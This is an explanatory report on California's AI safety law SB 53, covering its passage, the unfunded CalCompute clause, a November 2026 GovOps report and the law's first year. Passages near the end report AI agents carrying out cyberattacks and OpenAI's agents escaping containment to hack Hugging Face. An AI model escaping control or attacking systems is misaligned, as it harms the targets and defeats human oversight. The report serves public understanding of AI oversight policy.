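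The associations also worried about trade secrets and security. SB 53 lets companies redact sensitive material from published documents, and it exempts their incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests. As the associations pointed out, though, the exemption does not protect the state's files from hackers. They also wanted a 60-day period to correct violations and called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error. The final text bases the fine on the severity of the violation and excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it provides no correction period. Wiener did not amend the bill after 5 September.

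In a letter about an earlier version of the bill, Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said that companies would waste effort preparing for hypothetical disasters. The September text addressed part of the complaint by excluding, for example, risks from information that is publicly available in similar form.

Dixon's more basic objection at the hearing was that people with bad intentions would ignore the law. Wiener conceded that someone could always go rogue but said the bill would cover the large models that major laboratories were known to be building. Bauer-Kahan added that employees who wanted to keep the public safe could expose wrongdoing that a company would never admit.

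### The final votes and the signing

The privacy committee approved the bill 12–1 on 11 September. The next day the Assembly passed it 59–7, according to the roll call in the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025). Dixon voted for it. Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed to the changes 29–8 on 13 September, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). Some accounts wrongly attribute the 29–8 vote to the Assembly. No senator had voted against the bill in May, when it did not yet include the safety disclosures that industry opposed.

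Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Li had opposed SB 1047, but in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), she, Cuéllar and Chayes said that SB 53 moved California towards the principles in their report.

The governor's announcement credits Wiener and the working group but does not mention the co-sponsors. Wiener named all three in his own release after the bill passed. ESCAA's statement on the signing, *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), describes a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and the three groups. The public record shows that ESCAA testified, signed the joint letter and urged officials to act. It attributes the September negotiations only to Wiener and the wider coalition, and does not link any amendment to ESCAA alone.

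## What SB 53 has delivered since the signing

SB 53's transparency and whistleblower rules have applied since January 2026. Its provisions for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, take effect only if the Legislature funds them. As of early December 2026, fourteen months after Newsom signed the act, the Legislature had not funded them, and California had neither a public cluster nor an official body planning one.

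### What the CalCompute clause orders

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds section 11546.8 to California's Government Code. The section places a 14-member consortium within the California Government Operations Agency (GovOps), whose only task is to develop a framework for creating CalCompute.

| Seats | Who fills them | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The University of California, other academic research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
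| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Labour organisations whose workers AI affects | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Stakeholder groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates | Senate Rules Committee |

The secretary, who belongs to the governor's administration, therefore chooses a majority. Members receive expenses but no pay.

GovOps must send the consortium's report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. The report has seven required parts. It must survey California's existing cloud computing, estimate what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain, and suggest who might pay. It must propose a governance structure and rules of use, including a way to choose between users and projects. It must also cover the state's technology workforce, ways to give work to current public employees, and any proposed deals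 with companies or other nongovernmental bodies.

CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", but the section does not say who will own it. The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to place the cluster within the University of California "to the extent possible", so another host could be chosen. If the university hosts the cluster, the university may accept private donations for it.

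The section's final subdivision makes all of this operative "only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure", and SB 53 itself appropriated nothing. The condition covers the consortium and the deadline as well as the cluster, so GovOps will not break the law if 1 January passes without a report. SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, also made CalCompute depend on money in a budget act, according to the California Legislature's summary. ESCAA sponsored both bills, so the condition was not new to it in 2025.

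Even with an appropriation, section 11546.8 would produce only a framework, or written plan, for a computing cluster. It does not direct anyone to build the cluster, which would require a further decision to pay for machines, premises and staff.

### What the sponsors said it did

Economic Security Project's signing-day announcement, *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), said the law "creates CalCompute", a cluster that "provides AI infrastructure for startups, researchers, and entrepreneurs". It quoted Olle, ESCAA's director, saying "we have an investment in the computing power" for AI that serves the public. In a separate Economic Security California Action statement, Olle welcomed "the creation of a public option for computing power through CalCompute", which "arrives not a moment too soon". Neither release mentions the framework, the consortium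 or the need for an appropriation.

"Creates" is defensible as shorthand because SB 53 does give CalCompute a name and a place in state law, but "investment" is wrong because the act provided no money. ESCAA's statement is somewhat closer to the text, since it mostly describes what CalCompute will do, but it also presents the cluster as settled. A reader of either release would reasonably have concluded that California had decided to buy computing power. The Legislature's summary had already described the clause accurately in three sentences, so the groups could have been accurate without writing much more.

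### The 2026 budget

California's governor proposes a budget in January and revises it in May, before the Legislature passes it in June. CalCompute dropped out of the budget during the May revision, according to Daniel Romo, who directs an independent group called the 2026 CalCompute Consortium. His account appears in StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).

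The Senate's budget papers are consistent with Romo's account of the outcome. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 23 April includes a request from the governor for money to carry out SB 53, but for the Department of Technology. The department wanted one permanent manager and $360,000 in one-time funds for temporary staff or consultants, mainly to review the act's definitions and report on them each year. Committee staff recommended approval. GovOps had its own requests on the same agenda, including $4 million a year for college teaching grants, but none concerned CalCompute. The committee's agenda for 28 May listed five more GovOps items, on the teaching grants, a civil rights office, federal Pell grants (two items) and data sharing, and again none concerned CalCompute.

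These agendas come from one subcommittee and predate the final budget, so they are not enough to settle the matter. The April agenda shows no request for CalCompute, so Newsom may never have asked for the money. That casts some doubt on the story's implication that CalCompute was in his plans until it was omitted in May.

The agendas give no reason. The state faced projected deficits, and the Legislature's fiscal adviser urged it to reject the teaching grants partly to reduce them. But planning CalCompute would have cost little, since the consortium's members work without pay and section 11546.8 sets no minimum appropriation. Legislators may have worried more about the much larger cost that would follow a finished plan.

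### A consortium outside government

Romo's group went ahead without the appropriation. He told StateScoop that the group had already been working with GovOps, decided it had the connections to form a consortium itself, and received the agency's "blessing". The group includes researchers from seven California universities and people from New York's Empire AI.

The group has used several names, which makes its status easy to mistake. Its website calls it the UC CalCompute Coalition, but in a funding appeal on Manifund it called itself CalCompute, the name that SB 53 gives to the cluster. In the appeal, the group described itself as a nonprofit and "not a government agency". It also claimed "the mandate" to write the report, which goes further than the law does.

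Section 11546.8 requires the official report to come from the 14 appointed members, and nobody has appointed them. The independent group's report will therefore have the same legal standing as any other submission from the public. GovOps can borrow from it or pass it on, and a legislator can base a bill on it, but no one has to respond. Delivering it would not activate the CalCompute clause, or replace the official report if the Legislature later pays for one. GovOps' approval doesn't change this, because an agency cannot waive a condition set by statute.

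The statute also guarantees seats to unions and public-interest groups and lets the Legislature's elected leaders fill them. An independent group can invite the same people but doesn't have to.

The group planned to cover all seven of the statute's topics in three stages, starting with existing resources and costs in September 2026 and finishing with the workforce in December. In the Manifund appeal, it sought $13,700, with $10,000 to rent computing power and the rest for language models to speed up research and writing.

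On 1 December the report was still in preparation. Romo described it to StateScoop largely as a map of which institutions and communities have computing capacity, which need it and how they could share it. He wants to keep the map up to date after January. The map would be useful to universities whatever happens to CalCompute, but legislators deciding whether to fund a cluster will also need the cost estimate and the rules for access. The state's tracking page, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists the framework as due from GovOps on 1 January 2027 and shows no filing.

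ESCAA's part in these efforts is unclear. The UC CalCompute Coalition says it has been pressing for the appropriation and names the Economic Security Project and Encode as partners, but not ESCAA. The coalition may be using the national organisation's name loosely, since its site also credits the Economic Security Project with supporting SB 1047, the bill that ESCAA sponsored. Still, a partnership with the national charity does not show that its California affiliate lobbied for the money, and neither the coalition's site nor StateScoop reports that ESCAA did.

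### The GovOps report of November 2026

Newsom convened a panel of experts in September after AI agents carried out cyberattacks on governments, banks and private companies (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). On 16 November, GovOps published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which put CalCompute back on the state's agenda.

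Its main proposals would go well beyond SB 53. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) is devoted to these proposals and does not mention CalCompute.

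According to StateScoop, the GovOps report recommends establishing CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated resource. Independent researchers would use it to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. The money would come from a surcharge on the fees developers pay to independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess whether AI systems are safe.

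This would give CalCompute income without competing with schools or health care for general state funds, but the income may be slow to arrive. SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, gives GovOps until 1 January 2028 to certify the verification organisations, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Developers also have less reason to pay for verification until the state requires it, and a requirement has only been recommended.

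The amount a surcharge would raise is also uncertain. Empire AI's Beta system cost $40 million. At an illustrative surcharge of 10%, developers would have to pay $400 million in fees before California could afford the same machine. The Next Web reports that the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models to investigate a single incident, about a thousandth of that total. Compulsory testing of every frontier model could generate much larger fees than one investigation, but a modest surcharge would probably not pay for a cluster quickly.

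METR's investigation also illustrates the case for public computing power in safety work. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the access free of charge. A public cluster would make testers less dependent on such gifts when they study models they can run themselves.

ESCAA promoted CalCompute as a way to open the market to startups and researchers, whereas GovOps proposes it as one of the tools for checking large companies' models. The two uses could share a cluster, but they would compete for time on it. Romo supports the GovOps recommendation, but he told StateScoop that safety oversight was "such a small aspect" of what communities need. The recommendation has no legal force unless the Legislature acts on it, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

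### The transparency rules in their first year

The rest of SB 53 needed no appropriation, and it has had visible effects. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the act as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the claims. They call it a "critical first step" that has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They also conclude that California must strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several of the writers are close to the subject, which makes their criticisms more credible. Cuéllar helped lead the working group whose ideas the act follows and now works at Anthropic, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

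The weakness in incident reporting became public in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the breach below SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the act, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it meets the act's definition of catastrophic. A break-in that hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage is therefore exempt, unless it also involves deception that the act makes reportable. In August, OpenAI itself said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

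Outsiders can now judge companies against the frameworks they have published. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The watchdog could not sue OpenAI under the act, because only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties.

A framework is less useful to outsiders if its promises change without notice. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's account of a revision identified what had changed. The accounts did not identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, or 30% by a lenient one. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to identify these than changes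 that strengthened one. An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu reviewed part of it, with no second human coder, so the exact percentages may be imprecise. They also do not measure violations of SB 53, since the sample includes frameworks older than the act.

The study does identify a gap in SB 53, which requires a large developer to justify a material change to its framework but not to list what it changed. Anthropic publishes such a list for the compliance framework it maintains alongside its main safety policy, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list against them.

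Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish annual summaries of whistleblower reports. Until the first summaries appear, the public has no official count of either, because SB 53 exempts the underlying reports from public records requests.
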